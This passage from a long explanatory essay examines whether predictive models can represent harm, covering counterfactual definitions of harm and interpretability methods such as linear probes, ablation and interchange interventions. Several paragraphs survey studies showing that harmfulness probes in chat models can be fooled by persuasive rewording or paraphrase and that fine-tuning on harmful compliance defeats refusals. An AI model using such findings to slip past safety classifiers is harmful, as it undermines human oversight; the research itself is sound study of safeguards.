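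Combining trials with ordinary medical records can also help, because the treatment a patient would have received outside a trial may carry information about her. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) considers cases in which an analyst can calculate an exact, positive probability of harm. In those cases, knowing which treatment a patient was inclined towards rules out either harm or benefit for her.

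Even when the data do not determine the share harmed, they limit it. Kallus derives the narrowest possible range for a change from one option to another. If the data include no features that distinguish people, the share harmed is at least the fall in the recovery rate, or zero if the rate does not fall. It is at most the old recovery rate or the new death rate, whichever is smaller.

For an act as dangerous as the tenfold dose, this range can be narrow. Suppose 5% of patients like her would die on the usual dose and 20% on the tenfold dose. Then between 15% and 20% would die on the tenfold dose but survive on the usual one. If she takes the tenfold dose and dies, the probability that the usual dose would have saved her is between 75% and 100%. Outcome rates nearly settle the question here, provided they reflect the true effects of the two doses. A model that has only learned what tends to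 follow each order may get those effects wrong, because physicians give different doses to different patients.

When the range is wide, the prediction loss does not narrow it. Records generated by model 1 and model 2 have the same probabilities, so a network trained on either would have the same lowest possible loss. The network might represent either mechanism, but its training would not have favoured the correct one.

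### What the theorems say about agents

Richens and colleagues study agents that choose acts. They call an objective factual if it scores an act using only the act itself, the context and the actual outcome. Survival rates, costs and ordinary rewards are factual objectives. An act is strictly harmful if another act would give at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. In the example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 is available.

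Their main theorem assumes a default act and two other acts, where each act's best outcome is better than the worst outcome of either other act. Then, for any factual objective, some change in how acts lead to outcomes makes the objective strictly harmful, and retraining the agent after the change does not prevent this harm.

The proof uses pairs of environments like the two models above. Both environments have the same outcome rates and expected utilities, but one act does more harm than the alternative in the first and less in the second. A factual objective gives the act the same score in both, so it can't steer the agent away from the more harmful choice in both environments. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for expected harm from the expected utility. They prove that an agent maximising this quantity never chooses a strictly harmful act in any environment.

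In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the penalty favoured lower doses. Lowering the dose somewhat from the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. This calculation assumes that each patient's noise is the same at every dose, which a trial cannot confirm if it observes each patient at only one dose.

The theorem shows that a dangerous change exists, but not that one is likely. An objective also counts as strictly harmful if just one of the policies that maximise it is, so an agent indifferent between two acts might still pick the safer one. The proposed solution requires the structural causal model, which is rarely available, although Richens and colleagues note that those willing to be cautious can use an upper bound on harm instead.

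More importantly, the theorem is about objectives for choosing acts, and a purely predictive model's loss is not one. If someone used the model to estimate each treatment's survival rate and then picked the treatment with the highest, the theorem would apply to the whole system. But the theorem does not limit what a network can represent, which depends partly on its training data.

### Doubts about the comparison and the concept

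Outcome rates would be enough to identify harm if harm did not require comparing two possible outcomes for the same person. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment harms a population if its expected utility is lower than the standard treatment's. A randomised trial can measure this once researchers have chosen the utilities. By this standard, the two treatments with 80% recovery are equally good and neither is harmful.

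Their argument against the counterfactual definition is that it can rank treatments in a circle. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure:

| Option | Outcomes and scores |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
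| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and between 1/2 and 2/3 would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the new one helped at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. The expected score is 3.5 for all three options, so they rank equally under the interventionist definition.

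The circle arises because the rule counts patients regardless of how much each one gains or loses, and because the standard of comparison changes at each step. Richens and colleagues' formula accounts for the size of each loss and compares every treatment with one fixed default. For a given structural causal model, each treatment then has a single number for its expected harm, so ranking treatments by that number cannot produce a circle. A different default could still change the ranking.

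The interventionist definition also has a problem, because a treatment that killed half of the patients and saved the other half would count as harmless. Kallus argues that a change with no average effect may still harm many individuals, and that someone deciding whether to introduce it has reason to care about them. People who sue a hospital usually complain about what it did to them, regardless of its average effect on patients.

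Bradley draws a more radical conclusion from such disputes, calling harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposing to replace it with better-behaved notions (quoted in Beckers et al.). Beckers and colleagues think that causal models can resolve the cases that troubled him, but they accept that reasonable people will disagree about the default utility in their definition.

If Bradley is right, a search for the concept of harm inside a predictor may have no single target. A network trained on human writing might have one variable for injury, another for being worse off than expected and another for wrongdoing, and use whichever helped to predict the text at hand. (Classifiers for harmful requests avoid the problem by learning from examples that people have labelled.)

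### What text adds to outcome rates

Much of this argument concerns data consisting of treatments, patients' features and outcomes. Hospital records are close to that, but ordinary text contains much more. Pharmacology textbooks explain how warfarin slows clotting, inquests consider whether a patient would have survived on the correct dose, and relatives write that she had been well until the new prescription. For example, the two treatments have identical recovery rates, but anyone who reads that treatment 1 does nothing to the patients it fails to cure can work out that it harms nobody. A text predictor can learn from such sentences, so it is not limited to outcome rates.

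This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor can't learn about harm in principle. But the writers of these sentences never saw both outcomes for the same patient either. They inferred what would have happened from laboratory work, similar patients and general knowledge, and sometimes they guessed. The text is therefore a reliable guide to the counterfactual only when the writer had good reasons for the claim. A physician who believed in bloodletting, for example, could write in good faith that his patient would have died without it.

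A network could also predict causal statements without modelling causes. It could learn which claims people make about which drugs, just as it learns which adjectives go with which nouns. Alternatively, it could form something like a structural causal model and derive the claims from it. The two methods would produce much the same text about warfarin, because people have written about it at length, but they would differ more often for a new drug or an unusual combination of circumstances.

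The experiments on Othello and planetary orbits bear indirectly on this question. Othello-GPT learned to use the board, but the orbit network showed no sign of having learned Newton's law. Neither network was trained on explanations. If the orbit network had also been trained on physics textbooks, it might have learned to use gravity, or it might have learned to recite the inverse-square law without changing how it predicted orbits.

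Richens and colleagues mention neural networks that make useful counterfactual inferences, including one that generates the brain scan a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. Its designers built a structural causal model into it, so its success doesn't show that training a network only to predict would produce such a model.

A more direct test would give a base model descriptions of two invented drugs with the same recovery rate but different mechanisms, using figures that do not appear in its training data. Researchers could then compare the probabilities the model assigns to different statements about how many of the patients who died would have lived without treatment. If these probabilities changed correctly with the mechanism over many pairs, the model would be doing more than repeating familiar claims. A chatbot's answers would be weaker evidence, since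 its later training may have taught it to solve such problems. Even a base model that passed would have shown only that it can reason from a mechanism it has been given. The warfarin patient's chart records a dose, a high INR and a bleed but no mechanism, so the model would have to supply that itself.

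## Reading harm out of a model's activations

Researchers can also look for harm in a model's activations, usually with a linear probe. The probe learns from cases that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and the label can mean at least three things: that a request breaks a developer's policy, that people disapprove of some conduct, or that someone is worse off than she would otherwise have been. These often coincide, but not always. Asking how much warfarin would kill a man breaks most chatbots' policies, even if a novelist asks and nobody gets hurt. People disapprove of a lie even if it fools no one. And a pharmacist who types 50 milligrams instead of 5 may kill a patient without asking for anything forbidden or meaning any harm.

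### Fitting and testing a linear probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect cases and label each one, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless.
2. Run the model on each case and record its activation h at one layer. A text has many positions, so researchers take the last one or average over several.
3. Fit the probe, which computes p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The vector w has one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is an offset. The sigmoid turns the result into a probability that the case is harmful. Training adjusts w and b to lower the same kind of loss as in prediction training, now computed on the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The model itself does not change.
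4. Test the probe on new cases, ideally of a different kind or from a different source.

Many studies use an even simpler probe, the average activation for harmful cases minus the average for harmless ones. This difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a case's score is how far its activation lies along it. Researchers can also add the direction to a model's activations, which is called steering, and watch how the output changes.

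### A probe that learns the wrong thing

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, A and D. A measures how alarming the vocabulary is, and D measures how much damage to someone the text describes. The training cases all resemble the first two rows of this table, where alarming words and damage go together. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the fit gives A a weight of 2 and D a weight of 1, with an offset of −2.5. A gets more weight because it differs more between the two groups.

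| Sentence | A | D | 2A + D − 2.5 | Probability of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He poisoned her tea, and she died. | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| He sweetened her tea, and she slept. | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| The comedian killed, and the crowd died laughing. | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| The pharmacist typed 50 mg instead of 5, and she took it. | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The probe correctly classifies every case that resembles its training cases, but it misclassifies both new ones even though the activations contained D all along. If the researcher adds the last two sentences to the training cases with the correct labels and refits the probe, the weight on A drops to zero and the probe classifies all four correctly. So a harm probe may fail on new cases because of its training examples rather than because of the model.

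### Control tasks and their limits

A probe can also succeed because it has memorised the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this, using probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. A probe for these might simply learn that "walk" is a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. To build a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and relabels the whole text to match, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurs. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that does well on them has probably memorised them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the resulting measure:

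selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label parts of speech and found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

The measure assumes that the activations don't make random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. A probe in the paper scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, but other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. Activations that preserve the identity of each word may make even random labels easier to learn.

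For harm, a bigger limitation is that selectivity does not detect confounds. The probe in the example has only three parameters and could not memorise random labels for hundreds of sentences, so its selectivity would be high even though it mostly tracks vocabulary. Studies of harm therefore rely more on other controls. They compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the words, or test it on a new collection of cases or on pairs of cases with similar wording but different labels.

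### A moral direction in BERT

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski and colleagues, 2021), an early study in this area, looked for approval and disapproval. It describes a "moral direction" in BERT, a language model from Google. An action's position along this direction gives a score for whether one should do it. BERT was trained mainly to predict missing words in text, although it does not continue text as base models do.

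The label here is whether people approve or disapprove of an action, and Schramowski and colleagues say the direction reflects society's moral norms.

### Harmfulness and refusal in chat models

Most later work is about harmful requests to chat models. Developers train these models to refuse such requests, so a probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may only be detecting that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, but did not test base models.

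Researchers recorded a model's activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the fixed marker between the request and the reply. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the marker, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

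The team then computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those after the marker. At the best layer for each, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

Both directions could produce refusals, so the team needed a task where their effects would differ. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". A direction that only makes refusal more likely should leave the answer for a harmless request at "No". The refusal direction generally did this, whereas the harmfulness direction switched answers to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgement of a request, and not just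 its tendency to refuse.

After further training on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. Rewording affected the scores more, and some harmful requests written in persuasive language scored as harmless. *HARC* (2026) examined five families of chat models and found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in the prompt were clearly distinct in Llama and Gemma but more entangled in Mistral and Qwen.

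Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness score the model's belief. It measures whether an activation is closer to the average for harmful requests or harmless ones. The harmful examples came from public lists of requests that chatbots should refuse, so a question about lethal doses of warfarin could score high even if the model had no information about whether anyone would take them. The experiments also don't show whether the model learned the distinction from prediction or from the safety training that followed.

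### Trigger words and phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harmful requests mostly learn surface patterns. In chat versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, the probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test requests came from the same collections. Accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other collections, in one case from 99.4% to 0.4%, so the probe classified almost every harmful request in the new collection as harmless. A simple classifier using counts of words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original collections, so the probes had needed little more than the wording to do well there.

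To find out what the probes had learned, the team had another language model replace the harmful content of each request but keep the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When the requests were also paraphrased, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. They also wrongly classified as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process on a computer.

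These results are strong evidence against using such probes as safeguards without further checks. They are weaker evidence about the models, because the activations may contain a better distinction that the training examples did not require the probe to learn. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this more directly, using probes for five chat models trained on harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 on broad collections, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. With its original threshold, the probe for Llama blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

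But the harmful request still scored higher in most pairs, and new probes trained on matched pairs distinguished the two requests in all three models where Schwarz tried this. The activations therefore contained information that the original probes had not extracted, as in the example of the comedian and the pharmacist.

Schwarz's label is also closer to the ordinary meaning of harm. A request counts as harmful if granting it "would materially enable, facilitate, or carry out harm". That can depend on who is asking and why. Someone analysing malicious software for a company under attack and someone planning to spread it may use much the same technical language, and a probe provides no independent evidence of which of them is telling the truth.

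### What base models distinguish

Evidence about base models is thin, and much of it dates from 2026. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports the most direct test for harmful requests. Tsatsos trained probes on one Llama base model and three Qwen2.5 base models, using prompts from XSTest, a collection whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. For example, XSTest pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt that was missing from its training set.

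The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. So these base models' activations contain information about which requests are dangerous that simple word and letter counts do not capture.

This advantage was much smaller on OR-Bench, a collection that other researchers built differently, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. The XSTest labels are based on what a well-calibrated chatbot should refuse, so the study does not test whether the models distinguish people who are worse off from people who are not.

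A base model may also have learned about refusals during prediction training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pretrained Qwen models already refuse many harmful requests, which suggests that their training text included examples of chatbots refusing. A model trained only to predict such text can still learn a developer's policy from it. If we set the Qwen models aside for this reason, only Llama remains, and it provides the weakest evidence on new data. Its probe scored 0.91 on XSTest, but on OR-Bench it scored 0.67 against 0.64 for the text classifier, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

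Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked at disapproved conduct instead. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they computed a direction from short scenarios and used it to score human-labelled Reddit posts. All five directions separated the relevant posts from a comparison group in all seven base models. The effects were modest, with a reported AUROC above 0.55 in every case, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers measured each effect at the layer where the separation was largest, which makes it look stronger.

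They also steered these models and their chat versions. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. This suggests that the directions have some connection to how the models write about morality.

The care direction is the closest of the five to harm, but it distinguishes between kinds of wrongdoing. A cruel remark that its target never hears may count as a violation of care, while an honest dosing error may not. Yu and colleagues take the five separate directions as evidence against the theory that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. That conclusion depends on what each concern is compared with. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) instead trains a probe for each concern against matching neutral sentences. A care direction found this way may partly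 reflect what moral sentences have in common.

A model can distinguish harm without preferring to avoid it. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) compared base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with further-trained versions on 400 choices between a harmless option and a harmful one. Only the further-trained versions leaned towards the harmless option.

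### When the distinctions appear in training

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 360 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training, from a base model with 7 billion parameters. One set of probes separated toxic statements about minority groups from harmless ones, with accuracy that rose early in training and then fluctuated. Steering the later chat version with a direction from the halfway checkpoint roughly halved the share of its output that was toxic, so the chat model had kept at least part of a distinction that the base model learned through prediction.

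Probe accuracy also depends on the training text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that toxicity probes were more accurate on a model whose training text included toxic material than on one trained without it. This fits the compression argument, since a model that rarely has to predict toxic text has little use for a toxicity variable. Filtering out descriptions of violence may likewise leave a base model with a poorer representation of harm.

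*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a preprint, gives the most detailed timeline. It studies OLMo-2, a base model with 1 billion parameters. One set of probes distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy reached 76% after the model had trained for 1,000 steps and about 95% after 4,000. But a classifier that only counted words reached 86% on these sentences, so most of the probes' accuracy could come from single words.

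A harder set used milder words whose moral significance depends on the rest of the sentence. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three kinds of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the same contrasting words. Accuracy started near chance and levelled off at about 82% after 9,000 steps, less than 1% of the model's full training. It was 85% on the finished model, compared with 60% for a word-counting classifier.

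This is better evidence that the model combines words into a moral judgement, but the comparison favours the probe. A word-counting classifier treats "hurt" and "humiliate" as unrelated, while a language model represents similar words in similar ways, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting unpleasant words in general. This shortcut would tend to fail on the pair with the hungry and the wealthy stranger, because "hungry" is the less pleasant word but belongs to the better deed. A classifier that averaged the meanings of the words and ignored their order would be a fairer comparison.

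In a second single-author preprint, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson followed moral directions through the training of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. The researcher measured the cosine of the angle between the directions at each checkpoint and those at the end of prediction training, where a cosine of 1 means the directions are identical. The cosine was already 0.87 after 1,000 steps and rose to 0.999. Chat training then rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction's cosine with its closest counterpart in the base model was only 0.155, so chat training had built most of it.

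If this holds for other models, models learn to distinguish moral from neutral text through prediction, and later training adds most of the mechanism for refusing. The examples came from collections of fables, moral stories and ethical judgements, so this label is also about right and wrong.

### A test for someone made worse off

The labels in the main studies are these:

| Study | Type of model | What the label meant |
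|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | BERT, which fills in blanks | Conduct that people approve or disapprove of |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chat | Requests that a chatbot should refuse |
| Wang and colleagues | Chat | Malicious requests from public collections |
| Schwarz | Chat | Requests that would enable or carry out harm if granted |
| Tsatsos | Base, then later versions | Requests that a chatbot should refuse |
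| Yu and colleagues | Base and chat | Type of moral concern |
| Qian and colleagues | Base | Toxic statements |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Base, then chat | Moral content of a sentence or story |

None of them sorts cases by whether a particular person is worse off than she would otherwise have been. The probes for death in hospital, trained on a model of patient records, came closer in one respect, because their label was something that happened to a patient. But on the comparative account, a death is a harm only if the patient would have fared better without the act in question.

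A suitable test would use pairs of texts with the same act and the same outcome. In one text, a patient takes ten times her usual dose of warfarin and dies of a bleed, and an inquest finds that she would have lived on the usual dose. In the other, the same overdose causes the same fatal bleed, but the inquest finds that an undiagnosed heart condition would have killed her that night anyway. A probe that tracked death, carelessness or alarming vocabulary would give both texts similar scores. Other pairs could keep the injury fixed and vary the blame, by making the overdose deliberate in one text and the result of a typing error in the other.

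Suppose a linear probe on a base model separated the first kind of pair, ignored the difference in the second, and kept doing both on unfamiliar injuries where text classifiers failed. The activations would then contain information about harm that a weighted sum can extract, which would meet the information standard. The network might still make its predictions without using this information. It might also have no single variable for harm, because the probe's weights can add up separate signals for pain, death and lost chances that the network itself never combines.

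A probe's failure would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers might have chosen categories the model does not use, as happened with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT. A predictor might track a patient's loss relative to what her family expected, or to her health the day before, and a probe trained on the inquest's comparison could miss both.

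## Whether a representation must do causal work

A base model would meet the information standard if a probe on it could identify which patients an overdose had made worse off. Many philosophers ask for more, because almost everything contains information about something.

### Information in a bed frame

Light reflected from a hospital patient enters a camera above her bed and also strikes the bed frame, very slightly changing its surface. With perfect instruments and enough repetitions, someone could work out from the frame alone where she had been lying. The frame has mutual information with her position, meaning that learning the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, and a natural way to distinguish them is that only the thermometer has the function of representing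 temperature.

Someone who thinks that knowledge is just mutual information can treat this as a basic definition and build on it. On this view, information is accessible relative to a goal if it helps a system reach that goal, and the information in the bed frame doesn't help with any goal. A little noise would also erase the traces in the frame but not the camera's recording. The point about noise separates activations from bed frames, because a good probe relies on patterns that hold across many inputs, but it doesn't show whether the network uses those patterns. And requiring that information help a system reach a goal is another way of requiring that it do causal work.

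Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, set a much higher bar for information. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Dretske's standard requires that a signal, together with what the receiver already knows (k), make a fact certain. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a patient has a high INR (0.91) and that she is bleeding (0.91), but not that both are true (0.83 if the two are independent). By Dretske's standard, if 5 in 100 patients with identical charts never bleed, the model's activation does not carry the information that this one will. He allows an analyst to treat stable background conditions as fixed, such as an unbroken spring in a gauge, but patients' tolerance for warfarin varies too much for that. Mutual information comes in degrees,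 so it suits neural networks better.

Dretske's account of how information can be a cause is more useful. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. You can tell from the pattern who is at the door, while equally loud knocking in any pattern would rattle the windows. The information causes your belief that he is there only if the pattern causes it. An activation likewise carries many kinds of information, and deleting the whole activation would disrupt almost any prediction. To show that information about harm has an effect, a researcher has to change the part of the activation that carries it and leave the rest alone.

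Information in Dretske's sense is always true, so he uses learning to explain false beliefs. A child who has learned to recognise birds has an internal state whose role is to carry the information that something is a bird, and if an airplane triggers it, the child misrepresents the airplane. To find out what such a state is about, one tests cases where only some of the things it might represent are present. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, but a child who has learned "water" will not apply the word to rust, which also contains oxygen. For harm, the equivalent test would be a death that left nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.

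A state can have a cause and an effect without being a representation. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, give the example of a row of falling dominoes, each knocking over the next. The second domino does not represent the first, because the second's own fall explains everything that happens to the third. They argue that a state can represent something only if it can also occur when that thing is absent, and only if the system itself could discover the mistake.

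They think ordinary feed-forward networks fail this test. A network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old has detected the wrinkles correctly but has no way to detect its error about age. A model that reads a patient's chart entry by entry is in a somewhat better position, because a later entry may contradict the prediction its activations produced. If its state for "overdose" faded after a series of normal blood tests, that would be at least a simple form of correction.

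### The map on the sunken ship

Requiring use excludes the bed frame, but it may exclude too much. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint considers defining knowledge by its effect on action. He imagines a computer-driven go-kart that plans for a right turn it sees ahead. If someone swapped the turn for a left one at the last moment, the kart would handle it worse than if the turn had been a left all along. The drop in performance shows how much the kart's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the track. A simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do equally well either way. Adding a device that records everything its sensors detect would not change this, although the recorder might hold more information about the track than the planning kart does.

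Flint then describes a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone uses the map, so no action ever depends on it. The definition therefore implies that no knowledge accumulated on board, even though anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map. Flint concludes that a good definition should either recognise unused knowledge or explain why it is impossible.

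A commenter on the essay objects that the recorder and the map should be treated the same, since someone could also retrieve the recorder and read its data. They distinguish how much knowledge an object contains from how easily a given agent can extract it. Sailors can use a map almost at once, while someone with the recorder would first have to compute the shape of the track.

A harm variable that a linear probe can read is more like the map, because a weighted sum is a very simple computation. Both the researcher and a later layer of the network could easily extract the information, but only an experiment can show whether the later layer does.

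### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. The tests apply to a pattern of activations, meaning the activations that one part of a model produces across all the inputs of some task. Harding gives three conditions for the pattern to represent a property, and treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition:

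- **Information.** The pattern bears information about the property. The evidence is a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs.
- **Use.** The model uses this information to perform the task. The evidence is that its output gets worse after an edit that makes probes less certain about the property but hardly changes what probes find out about other properties.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can be wrong about the property. The evidence is an input on which the output improves after an edit that moves probes towards the truth, again with other properties left alone.

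The edits have to work for every plausible probe, because nobody knows how the later layers read an activation, and each probe only stands in for one way they might. Leaving other properties unchanged matters just as much. In one of Harding's examples, a model prefers "waves" to "wave" for the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher erases information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. If the edit also scrambled information about the sentence's grammatical structure, this result does not show that the model was using the information about which nouns are singular.

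Suppose a hospital-record model fails to detect the tenfold warfarin overdose because the physician entered the order in an unusual unit, so it gives a low probability to the bleed that follows. If editing the activation so that probes classify it as "overdose" raises that probability, then the model's misrepresentation of the order explains the error. Under the information standard alone, the activation would only be a weaker signal of an overdose.

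*Representation in large language models* accepts conditions close to the first two but argues that a general account should not make representation relative to a task. It also rejects the misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. For harm, there is some reason to name the task, because a model might use information about harm to predict an inquest's verdict but not to predict the next blood test. The question of whether the model uses the information would then have no good answer unless it specified a task.

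### Concepts that passed every test but one

A network can appear to have well-formed concepts and still fail a causal test. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) derived four tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts and applied them to five image models. The images belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline.

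Two of the tests require an ablation, an edit that removes information from an activation. If a probe reads a property along a direction v of length 1, the simplest ablation removes the activation's component in that direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The probe then gets the same value for every image, so it performs no better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick's method can repeat this step with new directions, and they reported results after one round. To pass, a model had to perform at chance on the removed attribute (33% for layout and shape, 50% for outline) and score above 75% on the other attributes, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

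| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Name images by the right visual features | About 98% correct |
| Same concept across contexts | Let a probe trained on some classes detect the attribute in others | Around 75% in the hardest setting, higher with more varied training |
| Modularity | Lose one attribute after ablation and keep the others | Largely passed |
| Causation | Stop using the removed attribute to name images, but keep using the others | All five failed |

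Grounding was also fairly robust. When colour matched the class in 99% of the training images, pretrained models still named about 75% of images correctly on a test where colour did not predict the class, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

In the causal test, for example, the probes could not detect the layout after ablation, but the classifier that named the images still distinguished layouts far more often than chance. Further rounds of ablation damaged all the attributes together. Lovering and Pavlick suggest the models may represent each combination, such as "dax", as a single unit and use that unit to name images. They also say the ablation may have failed, since it removes only information that a linear probe can detect.

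The result is limited evidence about networks in general, because the classifier that named the images was a linear probe that the researchers had trained on the network's final activations. The test therefore shows that two probes relied on different parts of an activation, but it doesn't show what the network would have used for a task of its own. None of the five models was purely predictive, either. Still, the experiment shows why a clean probe result, even one that generalises to new combinations, cannot replace a test of whether the network uses the representation.

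### Copying a state from one run to another

Ablation shows whether information matters but gives little evidence of what it stands for. Interchange interventions are more specific. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, copies part of an activation from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The researcher predicts the new output from a hypothesis about what the copied part stands for. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model's output matches the prediction.

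Here is an invented example. A model predicts either a bleed or a discharge after a warfarin order, and it predicts a bleed only if the patient received an overdose and no antidote. The hypothesis is that one part of the activation, V, stands for "overdose", and that later layers combine it with whether the chart lists an antidote. The researcher copies V from source to base in four pairs:

| Base chart | Source chart | Predicted output if V means "overdose" | Model's output |
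|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, no antidote | Overdose, no antidote | Bleed | Bleed |
| Overdose, no antidote | Usual dose, no antidote | Discharge | Discharge |
| Usual dose, antidote | Overdose, no antidote | Discharge | Bleed |
| Overdose, no antidote | Overdose, antidote | Bleed | Discharge |

The hypothesis correctly predicts the output for two of the four pairs, so its interchange accuracy is 50%. A rival hypothesis, that V means "a bleed is coming", correctly predicts all four. Both are right for the first two pairs, so a researcher who tested only those would have reported 100% for either one.

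When a hypothesis passes for every pair, the algorithm it describes is a causal abstraction of the network:

N(b ← s) = A(b ← s), for every base b and source s

N(b ← s) is the network's output on b after the researcher copies the chosen part from s, and A(b ← s) is the hypothesised algorithm's output after the same swap. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives a definition of this kind that covers all pairs of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) requires agreement only on a chosen set of pairs, which is all an experiment can check. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that changing the network and then simplifying it should give the same result as simplifying it and then making the corresponding change. It also points out that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Passing the test is informative only if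 the algorithm is much simpler than the network.

### Three ways the tests go wrong

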